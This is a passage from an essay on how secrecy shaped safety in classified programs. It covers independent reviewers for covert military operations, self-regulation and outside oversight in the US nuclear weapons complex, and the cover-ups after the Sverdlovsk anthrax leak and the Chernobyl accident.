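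The contractors later argued in court that the government already knew a great deal about building stealth aircraft from its other secret programs, and that its failure to share this knowledge excused their failure to deliver. They had a strong motive to argue this, because the government wanted more than $1 billion back. No court decided whether they were right, because a trial of the claim would have exposed military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they had stood when the contract ended.

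### The risk of adding reviewers

The planners of the two military operations had good reasons to limit access. In Tehran, a leak could have led the militants to move or kill the hostages, or to ambush the rescuers. Holloway's group agreed that the mission depended completely on secrecy, and the task force did preserve it until the accident. The Cuban planners had to worry about Castro's agents among the exiles in Miami, where gossip traveled quickly. One CIA agent landed secretly in Cuba by boat, and within three days his family in Miami knew when and how he had arrived.

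A simple calculation shows how much a few reviewers might reduce a mission's chance of success. Suppose that chance is 50% if the mission stays secret, and any leak ruins it. Adding five people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking lowers the chance of success by about a quarter of a percentage point. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the loss is about 2.5 points. The review is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than that. The required improvement should be larger when a leak would do more harm than an ordinary failure, as in Tehran. The hostages survived the failure at Desert One and came home the following January, but they might not have survived an ambush at the embassy.

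Kirkpatrick and Holloway's group both thought a small group of reviewers was worth the risk. Kirkpatrick recommended that the Board of National Estimates, or another body with no part in clandestine operations, evaluate every major covert plan using all the available intelligence. He also wanted a board of senior officers, including some from the Pentagon and the State Department, to reassess each project regularly. Holloway's group proposed a few carefully chosen reviewers, possibly including a retired CIA officer, who would work apart from the planners and examine worst cases. Similar groups could check the safety of secret AI projects.

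At the Bay of Pigs, such a group could probably have exposed the main flaw. The group would have needed only one or two analysts who knew Cuba, and most of the evidence was already on file. In the Iranian case, reviewers would probably have insisted on a written plan and might have pressed for a full rehearsal and more helicopters. The planners had over five months, enough time for a review. Reviewers would have been less likely to notice the dust, which appeared in one table of a long plan, though a pilot or forecaster would have been more likely to catch it than a general.

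Access to the plans alone would not have been enough. The Joint Chiefs knew about the Cuban plan but never studied the final version in writing, and they considered the operation the CIA's responsibility. The A-12 analyst found the overrun, but the program manager kept reporting that all was well. Kirkpatrick anticipated this problem and recommended a formal way to get reviewers' conclusions to national policymakers.

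## Secret programs that regulate their own safety: the US nuclear weapons complex

Qualified reviewers often got inside the plants that made American nuclear weapons, and they found serious faults. But the agency they advised also had to produce the weapons, and for more than forty years nobody outside it could make it follow their advice. Under this arrangement, called self-regulation, an organization sets and enforces its own safety rules, and no outside body can inspect or overrule it.

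### One agency, two jobs

The Manhattan Project regulated its own safety because it was a secret wartime program with no outside supervisor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued this arrangement in peacetime. It made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responsible both for making nuclear weapons and for setting whatever standards it thought necessary to protect health and property. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history prepared for the safety board of that name, notes that the act did not specify how to do this. Companies such as DuPont ran the plants under contract.

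In 1948 an advisory panel to the Atomic Energy Commission warned that disposing of radioactive waste by the methods then in use would, over decades, present "the gravest of problems". The commission was free to disregard the warning, and the plants kept putting waste into tanks and burial grounds.

A 1954 law let private companies own reactors but required them to get a license from the AEC. The weapons plants needed no license because the government owned them. At first this made little difference, since the AEC relied on experts' judgment of each case for both. But officials needed written standards to justify refusing a license, the public could ask for hearings, and courts could review the decisions. The rules for civilian reactors became stricter and more detailed. For the weapons plants, AEC staff wrote safety orders into the contracts without public notice, and contractors tended to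 treat them as long-term goals. The AEC could in theory have canceled a contract, but it depended on the contractors for its weapons.

In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and police nuclear power. It gave regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. The weapons plants went to another new agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, which both ran and regulated them. The law still describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of these plants, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* by Sosson (2026), a department official.

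Secrecy and self-regulation reinforced each other. With no outside inspectors, officials decided what the public could learn about the risks, and a public that knew little had no reason to demand inspectors. In 1946, for example, staff at the Hanford plutonium site wanted to know whether radioactive iodine was building up in farm animals. According to ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee that in the 1990s reviewed government radiation experiments, a Hanford biologist posed as a Department of Agriculture expert and toured local farms with two security agents. He held a radiation detector to the animals' throats while the farmers were looking elsewhere.

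In 1954 Hanford's radiation safety chief, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials worried about bad publicity, but they also had a genuine security reason for secrecy, because figures on the river's contamination might have let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. They published no figures and issued no warning about the fish until many years later.

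Other motives for secrecy had less to do with the Soviet Union. Mark Goodman, who studied the government's deliberate releases of radiation, found that the AEC's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the agency and its officials from lawsuits. In 1984 the Energy Department argued in court that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from the ordinary law on hazardous waste and restricted the release of data about nuclear materials. Environmental groups had sued over the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. The judge disagreed with the department, which had to begin obeying environmental laws but still regulated its own nuclear safety.

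### The Green Run

After detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by the radioactive gases they gave off. It practiced at Hanford, but its aircraft lost the trail within two miles because the plant by then released too little gas. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which then ran Hanford, agreed on a run that would release more.

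Hanford made plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released iodine-131, a radioactive iodine that collects in the thyroid. Half of it decays every eight days, so the plant normally stored the fuel for 90 days or more, leaving less than a thousandth of the original iodine. On the night of December 2, workers began dissolving fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held a quarter of its iodine. They also left the exhaust scrubbers off. The test was called the Green Run because the fuel was fresh, or "green".

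According to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by the congressional auditors at GAO, Hanford recorded a release of about 7,800 curies of iodine, roughly twice the prediction. A later recalculation put it at 11,000. The wind shifted and the cloud lingered near the ground, partly over towns. On some vegetation, Hanford's staff measured contamination at 400 times the level they considered safe for livestock in the long term.

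The planners and the Hanford employees who took the readings knew about the release, but the people living downwind did not. The first documents about it came out in 1986, and the government declassified most of the test report in 1989, after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Parker wrote in December 1949 that the risk had been negligible but that the radiation safety staff would resist a repeat. Two officials who had helped run the test later disagreed about whether the Air Force had insisted on going ahead in bad weather.

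Nobody at Hanford knew yet that people, especially children, take in most of this iodine by drinking milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated grass. One of the scientists responsible for the test later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known. Secrecy did not cause this ignorance, but it kept families from taking even simple precautions. ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the test had to be secret, but pointed out that the government can sometimes warn people of a risk without explaining the reason for it.

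Sources disagree about how much harm the Green Run did. The National Park Service blames it for cancers and other long-term illness among people downwind, while ACHRE judged its effects on public health quite limited. ACHRE's view is more plausible for this one night, because Hanford had already released about eighty times as much iodine, nearly 685,000 curies, between 1944 and 1947. Those routine releases were the larger hazard and were just as secret. A federal study completed in 2002 found no link between estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease in more than 3,000 people exposed as children.

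### Two fires at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver, Colorado, shaped plutonium into the cores of bombs. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air without a spark, so workers handled the metal in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. On September 11, 1957, plutonium caught fire in a glove box in Building 771. The fire spread to the filters that kept plutonium out of the exhaust air and burned through many of them. Firefighters hesitated to use water because it might set off a chain reaction. Nobody reliably measured how much plutonium went up the stack.

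The plant's managers and the AEC knew that the filters had burned. The public learned of the fire from short newspaper reports, which carried assurances that it had spread no significant contamination.

A larger fire on May 11, 1969, caused tens of millions of dollars in damage and nearly breached the roof. An AEC general told Congress the following year that a somewhat bigger fire could have contaminated hundreds of square miles. The plant had not applied all the lessons of the 1957 fire. It still had combustible shielding around the glove boxes, and the area where the fire began had no automatic sprinklers.

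This time the AEC announced the fire promptly but said that no significant amount of plutonium had left the site. Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, doubted this. He and a colleague collected soil outside the fence and reported in early 1970 that it contained plutonium. The AEC confirmed their finding but said that most of the plutonium had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked for years in an outdoor storage yard, and some from the 1957 fire. AEC staff had already known about both of these older releases, which the agency revealed while defending itself over the new fire.

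### The Savannah River reactors

DuPont ran five reactors for the government at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, making plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen, for nuclear weapons. On September 30, 1988, members of Congress released a memo that a DuPont employee had written in 1985. It listed 30 significant reactor incidents since 1957. In 1960, for example, operators restarting a reactor let its power climb much too fast. In 1970, a rod melted and contaminated a neighboring room, which took about 900 people three months to clean.

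The public had not heard of these incidents, and senior Energy Department officials said they had not either. DuPont replied that it had reported them all to the government's office at the site. If so, the office did not pass the reports on to Washington. Staff there had the clearances to read them, so compartmentalization is a poor explanation. The local office worked closely with DuPont and was responsible for meeting production targets, and apparently nobody in Washington demanded the reports.

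The way DuPont ran the reactors may have been more dangerous than any incident on the list. Offenhauer cites testimony to Congress that between 1979 and 1986 four of the reactors ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling systems could have handled in an accident. The department began reducing power only in late 1986, under pressure from outside reviewers and a Senate committee.

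### How self-regulation lost its defenders

After the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked for an independent study of his department's large reactors. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published the results in October 1987. *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* found that the American reactors did not share Chernobyl's particular instability. But they were aging, they had filters instead of the strong containment buildings used at civilian reactors, and nobody understood well enough how they would behave in a severe accident. The report described the management as a loose system of "largely self-regulated contractors". The department relied on these contractors to find safety problems, partly because its own staff had less technical skill.

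The reviewers could make these findings because they had access to classified plants, and publication made the findings hard to ignore. That same month, the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported critics' complaints that the department allowed shortcuts forbidden at commercial plants. Senator John Glenn had been collecting evidence for years, and his hearings had revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked over three decades from a uranium plant at Fernald, in his home state of Ohio. The Cold War was also winding down, which weakened the case for putting production first.

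Congress agreed fairly easily that the plants needed outside oversight, but argued about how strong it should be. One bill would have let an outside administrator shut down a dangerous plant. Opponents feared that a regulator with that power would cause delays in weapons production that amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not want the job, saying it had never dealt with weapons production and lacked the resources. In September 1988 Congress settled on a board that could investigate and advise but not give orders.

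By then the complex was coming to a halt. Savannah River had stopped making tritium in August for safety reasons, and that autumn the department closed Building 771 at Rocky Flats after three people were exposed to radioactive material, as Time reported in *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats*.

In 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency needed a search warrant and a ruse to inspect Rocky Flats, a plant owned by another part of the government. Dozens of agents raided it on June 6, after getting in by arranging a meeting with its managers about a supposed threat from environmental extremists. Rockwell International, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors never brought charges over the most dramatic suspicion behind the raid, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night.

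James Watkins, a retired admiral who had become Energy Secretary that March, announced reforms three weeks later. He openly criticized the complex's secrecy and its single-minded devotion to production. Over the next three years, inspection groups called "tiger teams" visited 35 sites and recorded thousands of faults. The teams worked for the Secretary, so the department was still regulating itself, though more strictly.

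### A board that can look but not order

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats for experts in nuclear safety, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It can visit plants, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and require reports from the Department of Energy. Its strongest tool is a formal public recommendation, which the Secretary of Energy must answer by a deadline and may reject, but only publicly. The Board cannot fine anyone, change a procedure or close a plant.

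The Board's members and staff hold clearances, so secrecy need not keep them out. The law requires the Secretary to give them "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for their duties, as under the ordinary need-to-know rule, but the Board, rather than the department it inspects, judges what its work requires.

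According to Offenhauer, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the Board made in its first twenty years, an impressive record for a body that could not issue orders. However, the figure comes from a history that the Board itself commissioned, and acceptance does not show that the department carried out the recommendations. The department later rejected a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plants at Savannah River. The Board also did not fully end self-regulation. A 1998 summary by federal auditors, reproduced by the watchdog Los Alamos Study Group, says that, with few exceptions, the department still regulated nuclear and worker safety itself "in the name of national security".

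### The Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board needs three members for a quorum. By August 2025 it had two, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. In October a second departure left only Patricia Lee, a specialist in radiation protection, as the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* reported. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board could no longer issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum, which would come by January 2026. It still had no quorum in April 2026. Its staff could keep inspecting and writing letters, but formal recommendations are the only Board advice that the Secretary must formally accept or reject.

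Access then deteriorated quickly. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, the Board (2026) reported eight and told Congress that its difficulties were the most significant in its history. The department had excluded the Board's staff from a regular telephone call on safety across the weapons sites and from meetings about hazardous experiments in Nevada, and had denied them weekly reports from Y-12. The Board could not complete a review of electrical testers used on nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be extremely dangerous.

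Many of the refusals followed a memo that two senior department officials sent to their field offices on March 10. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached it to a letter of protest in April. In the memo, the officials stress that the Board only advises and that its authority does not cover every building on a site or the safety of the weapons themselves. They also forbid staff to share draft safety rules or internal deliberations. Staff who think a request may exceed the Board's authority must withhold the information and ask headquarters.

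The Board has a much stronger legal argument than the department on draft rules, although the department is right that the Board's role is limited, and the Board does not claim to oversee weapon design. Congress amended the law after a similar dispute in 2018, and the new wording forbids the Board to publish deliberative information. That ban would make little sense if the Board were not allowed to see such information. The memo cites the clause that excludes weapon safety but leaves out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any information on weapons that it needs for its work.

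The department justified the eight refusals by saying the meetings were internal, the documents were drafts, or the subject lay outside the Board's role. It did not cite a missing clearance in any of them. People with clearances and long experience of these plants therefore lost access for reasons that had little to do with keeping secrets from an enemy.

The dispute was still open in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the missing reports, schedules and databases. Critics at a briefing that the Arms Control Association (2026) covered in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight of the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* also objected to Project Velocity, a department initiative that they believe is meant to weaken safety rules to increase production.

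The weakened Board can still find hazards and make them public. In June 2026 a glove box caught fire at the Los Alamos plutonium plant, and the Board told Congress that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that most glove boxes there lack the automatic fire-suppression systems that the rules require. Both big fires at Rocky Flats also began in glove boxes.

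### Clean-up and compensation

The Energy Department's financial statements in the early 2020s put the cost of the remaining environmental clean-up at more than $500 billion. Hanford accounts for the largest share. It has 177 underground tanks that hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and dozens of them are thought to have leaked. At Rocky Flats, contractors demolished the plant and finished the main clean-up in 2005 for about $7 billion, though the most contaminated part of the site remains closed to the public.

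Secrecy did not create most of this bill, because making tens of thousands of warheads would have produced a great deal of waste under any regulator. But a regulator able to act on the 1948 warning could have required better tanks and records when both were cheap.

In 2000 Congress set up a compensation program for workers who became ill from working at the weapons plants. It pays $150,000 plus medical costs for many cancers linked to radiation, and up to $250,000 more for lost wages and impairment. By the mid-2020s the Department of Labor had paid out more than $25 billion. Claims normally depend on an estimate of the radiation dose a worker received. For some groups of workers, the surviving records are too poor to estimate a dose, so the program presumes that certain cancers came from their work.

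These payments show that the government eventually gave up its long-standing practice of contesting claims that the plants had made people ill. They do not prove that the plants caused each illness, because the law gives claimants the benefit of the doubt and many people in any large workforce develop cancer.

### Production pressure or secrecy?

Defenders of the old system have a reasonable case. During the war, officials feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had one. Few people outside the complex knew as much about handling plutonium as those inside it. No American production reactor exploded, no weapon accident produced a nuclear yield, and the department's record on ordinary workplace injuries was good.

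Hanford's reduction of its iodine emissions is probably the best evidence in favor of letting secret programs regulate their own safety. In 1947 the AEC reviewed the safety of its plants, and an advisory panel concluded that the risks accepted in wartime were no longer appropriate. By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions by a factor of 1,000. The AEC did this in secret, with no outside regulator to force it.

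The accident record is limited evidence of safety. Injury statistics include falls and crushed fingers but miss cancers that appear decades later. The absence of a reactor disaster also doesn't prove much. The 14 production reactors ran for a combined total of roughly 300 years. Even if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident per year, which most people would consider far too high, there would have been about a 74% chance of no severe accident in that time.

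Production pressure explains the timing of the risks better than secrecy does. Hanford was as secret in 1949 as in 1945, but its routine emissions fell after the wartime rush ended. Savannah River's high power levels coincided with the arms build-up that began under Presidents Carter and continued under Reagan. A Board employee later recalled that busy plants put off maintenance and upgrades during those years. The Navy's reactor program is also secretive but has a strong safety record, which is further evidence that secrecy alone does not make managers careless.

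Secrecy better explains why the risks lasted so long. Until 1974 the AEC both ran the weapons plants and promoted civilian nuclear power, so it had reasons to go easy on safety in both. The civilian side tightened its rules as licensing exposed it to hearings and lawsuits, while the weapons side changed much less. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed wide reforms. Two years later, an internal review found only isolated improvements at the Energy Department's reactors. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons plants faced heavier production demands and belonged to the government. But at Savannah River, the department began lowering the reactors' power within months after the outside review began, while the country still wanted tritium.

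Compartmentalization in the strict sense played a smaller part. Parker knew about the iodine and the fish, the managers of Rocky Flats knew about the filters and the drums, and DuPont kept a list of its own incidents. They could see the hazards, and most could report them to a superior. But their superiors also had a production target to meet, and nobody outside knew enough to object.

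## Secrecy after an accident: Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

American weapons plants hid many accidents from the public, but the people handling an accident usually knew what had happened. In the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, doctors treated dying patients for days before they identified the disease, and nobody told them where it had come from.

The last of the five steps is learning from an accident. When secrecy blocks it, doctors and rescuers have to guess what they are dealing with, other sites keep running equipment with the same fault, and outside scientists cannot check the official explanation.

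### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In 1979, Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Compound 19, a military microbiology institute, was in its southernmost district. On April 2, anthrax spores escaped from the compound and drifted south on the wind. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin and occasionally from infected meat. Catching it by breathing in spores is rare and usually fatal without early treatment.

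*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs what followed the release. The first victims fell ill on April 4. The military did not notify the civilian authorities, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and hospital officials heard only that they should prepare for some kind of infectious disease. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11, nine days after the release. By the end of that day, at least 21 people had died.

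The city then responded energetically. Ambulances took most suspected cases to a single hospital, and medical teams visited patients' homes and gave their families antibiotics. From mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people in the district, and about 80% of them received at least one dose. Military personnel took little or no part in the response.

Officials said the victims had caught the disease from contaminated meat and sick animals. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, and guards at checkpoints confiscated and burned it. But fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which makes little sense as a precaution against bad meat. Someone in authority may have suspected that the disease had another source.

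Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, rejected the official account at once. He recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that the timing and pattern of the cases pointed to a single airborne release, and that he and his colleagues knew the meat story was "utter nonsense". They still spent months seizing and testing meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took medical records from his office. Troianovski (2021), in *Soviets Denied Anthrax Lab Leak. Truth Came Out A Decade Later*, reported that it also ordered doctors to keep silent. Romanenko could recognize the hazard without access to any compartment, but he could not act openly on what he knew.

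### Tracing the release

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent years asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists into Sverdlovsk. His team went in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993.

The hospital records were gone, so the team worked from a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government used to compensate their families. The researchers interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, read the gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. These sources gave them details of 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

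They then worked out where the patients had probably been during the day in the week of April 2. They knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

Five of the victims were army reservists whose class schedule helped to date the accident. They lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on the morning of April 2. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between then and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. It rarely did so again that month.

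Animals had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. Bad meat could explain why both sheep and people fell ill, but not why the cases lay along a single line that matched one day's wind. The order of events did not fit the official account either. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on April 5, a day after the first person fell ill. Soviet documents mention a sheep slaughtered on March 28, but the team found no diagnosis for it.

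The map left little doubt about where the spores came from, but the team did not learn how they got out or what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing. It also could not explain why none of the victims was younger than 24.

Soviet secrecy left some outsiders too trusting and others too alarmed. Western analysts suspected that Soviet scientists had modified the bacteria to make them deadlier, a suspicion that took 37 years to disprove, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) read the bacteria's DNA in preserved tissue from two victims. It resembled that of natural strains and showed no sign of genetic engineering or drug resistance.

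### Yeltsin's admission and the missing filter

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, when he was president of Russia, he was quoted as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and within months the head of his own committee on biological disarmament publicly doubted that the military was to blame. Some Russian officials still defend the meat story, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

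The best-known explanation of the leak comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but that nobody recorded the removal in the logbook, so the next shift started the machines without a filter.

Alibek did not work at Compound 19 and heard the story of the missing filter from others. Sahl and colleagues also mention filters compromised during maintenance, citing local sources, but those sources may not be independent of his. The 1994 map supports a release from the compound on a single day. A missing filter would explain that, but so would other faults. Alibek also dated the accident to the last Friday in March, three days before the date indicated by the wind and the reservists' classes. The story is plausible, but nobody has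 confirmed it. If it is true, the accident began with a careless handover between shifts, much like the unlogged leak at Y-12 in 1958, and secrecy did not cause it.

### Cover stories

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its program to develop them. In *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, Raymond Zilinskas (2006) describes how the program's managers kept it so secret that scientists in one ministry hardly ever knew what those in another were doing. The Ministry of Defense ran its own institutes, including the one at Sverdlovsk. Other work went on at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug maker. Most of the scientists and technicians on projects run through Biopreparat and the civilian ministries did not know the projects' ultimate purpose.

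Each secret activity had a "legend", a cover story that gave it a peaceful or defensive purpose. Work on a dangerous virus, for example, would pass as vaccine research. The country's real program of defense against biological attack also served as a legend for the weapons program. If a regional official became curious about a Biopreparat laboratory, its staff would say that the work was defensive and therefore secret. In the early 1990s, officials at Compound 19 kept to a similar account, saying that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine and knew of no leak.

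The military could have kept this cover story and still told the hospitals that anthrax had escaped, because a vaccine laboratory can leak anthrax too. The commanders may have feared that foreign experts would ask why vaccine research had killed people several kilometers away. That risk was real, but they could have privately warned the city's doctors, who were already under orders to keep quiet.

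### What the silence changed

An early warning would have mattered most for people who were not yet ill. Victims died on average three days after their first symptoms, which left doctors little time to treat them. But anthrax can take weeks to develop. In the case list of Meselson and colleagues, at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill on April 12 or later, at least ten days after the release. The bacteria had no known drug resistance, so antibiotics given in the first days of April might have saved many of these people.

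The number 27 is not an estimate of the lives lost to secrecy. Nobody knows how soon the staff of Compound 19 noticed the leak. People kept falling ill until mid-May, so treatment would have had to last for weeks, and some people would have stopped taking it. Doctors also identified anthrax by April 11 without the military's help.

The meat story probably did harm even after that date, because it directed antibiotics to the wrong people. Patients' households were treated because families share meals, but many victims had breathed in the spores at work, and anthrax does not spread from person to person. Eighteen of the 77 known patients worked at one ceramics factory in the strip, ten of them in the same large building. Their coworkers needed the drugs more than relatives who had spent that Monday in another part of the city. The factory had about 1,500 daytime employees, and roughly 7,000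 people lived in the neighborhood between it and the army base. Since the city could vaccinate more than 40,000 people, it could probably have given antibiotics to everyone in both groups.

The death toll remains uncertain. Soviet physicians reported 64 deaths in 1988, close to the 66 that the American-led team confirmed, while Alibek heard there were about 105. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions a claim of as many as a thousand, and says that the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Some records survived, since the government compiled its compensation list from KGB files. The lower figures are better supported, though the team did no interviews inside Compound 19 and could have missed deaths there.

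It is much harder to tell whether the accident made the program itself safer, because the Russian military has never opened its files. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the government's response to an earlier accident. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of a military institute near Moscow, unknowingly caught plague during an experiment. He traveled to the capital and infected two other people, and all three died. Health authorities quickly contained the outbreak, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island. Alibek wrote that Soviet leaders responded similarly to Sverdlovsk, moving production to a plant in Kazakhstan. Relocating a laboratory protects nearby residents but does not alert staff at other laboratories to check their filters.

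Some of the lesson may have spread informally. Zilinskas says that Biopreparat's scientists picked up secrets from military colleagues at work or while relaxing together, and Alibek evidently heard about the filter from someone. Such gossip could have led a careful manager to check the logbook. But it reached people by chance, and the version Alibek passed on seems to have had the wrong date.

### Why outside experts found the meat story plausible

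American intelligence agencies correctly blamed a leak from the military compound. The CIA brought in Meselson to help it weigh the explanations, according to Statecraft's *how to catch a lab leak*. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak came to the United States to present the official account. They described 96 cases, attributing 79 to eating infected meat and 17 to infection through the skin. Meselson and three of his later co-authors found their case plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

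The account was persuasive because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution, livestock south of the city had died of it, and the physicians had dealt with real patients. American scientists also had some reason to distrust their own government. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the Reagan administration had linked Sverdlovsk to a charge that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a poison called "yellow rain". Meselson and others had found that the supposed poison was mostly bee droppings.

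The evidence that could settle the matter was all in Sverdlovsk: the victims' addresses, workplaces and autopsy notes. Meselson, who was over sixty by the time he got there, deserves some credit for continuing to ask for it after hearing a story he found plausible.

### Reactor flaws that the operators did not know about

Telling foreign scientists or the residents of Sverdlovsk about the leak might have exposed the weapons program to outsiders. This reason for secrecy is much weaker for people who run the same equipment as the site that had the accident. They already know most of the design, so a warning reveals little, and they are the most likely to repeat the accident. The Soviet nuclear power industry kept such people poorly informed for more than a decade.

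The reactors at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, were RBMKs, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. First, under some conditions, when more of the cooling water boiled, the chain reaction sped up and boiled still more water. Second, the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to slow it down, had lengths of graphite hanging below them. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed aside water that had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction in the lower part of the reactor briefly sped up. If many rods went in at once, an emergency shutdown could begin with a surge of power.

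*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes two earlier warnings. The first came on November 30, 1975, when an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a commission set up by the ministry that had designed the reactors understood that the design was at fault. The institute in charge of the science wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. A Soviet inquiry, whose findings the agency reprinted, concluded that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

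Operators received a new rule that required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the reactor and shut it down if the figure fell lower. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. The plant's equipment also gave them no sign that the figure was urgent, since a computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it and no alarm sounded when it was too low.

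The second warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered the effect of the graphite. Tests on Chernobyl's fourth reactor showed it at about the same time. The chief designer informed every RBMK plant of the effect, whereas the plants never learned the truth about Leningrad. He said he would limit how many rods operators could raise all the way, but he never imposed the limit, and the plants did not change their instructions. Apparently most people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

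On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running an electrical test at low power with almost all the control rods raised. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA report calls the descending rods probably a decisive factor, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of only seven rods in the reactor, the shutdown system would have sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced a list of improvements, including a new minimum of 30 rods. They could hardly have done this so quickly unless the designers had already understood the problem.

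Better information might not have prevented the disaster. The operators broke the 15-rod rule, and the agency's advisers still thought they had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot. But people are more likely to break a rule if they think it only keeps the power even than if they know it stops the emergency shutdown from blowing up the reactor. The Soviet inquiry thought the operators might have behaved differently if they had known of this danger. Redesigning the rods, which engineers had proposed before the accident, would have been more reliable than any warning.

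The IAEA report puts less weight on formal secrecy than on poor communication between the plants and the designers, a weak regulator and a general neglect of safety. But in the Soviet case, these problems are hard to separate from secrecy. The ministry that designed the reactors also built the country's nuclear weapons, and until 1984 one of its own divisions supervised reactor safety. The ministry was used to keeping secrets and had its own mistakes to hide.

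Soviet scientists also left the rods out when they explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed the operators and cited a nonexistent rule against running the reactor at such low power. The agency's advisers found the explanation plausible and did not look for another. But the Soviet account included figures on the state of the reactor just before the accident. Some foreign analysts put these into their own models, had trouble reproducing such a large surge, and suggested the rods as an additional cause. Soviet experts admitted the flaw in 1987, about a year after the Vienna meeting. At Sverdlovsk, where outsiders had no comparable data to check, the meat story lasted thirteen years.

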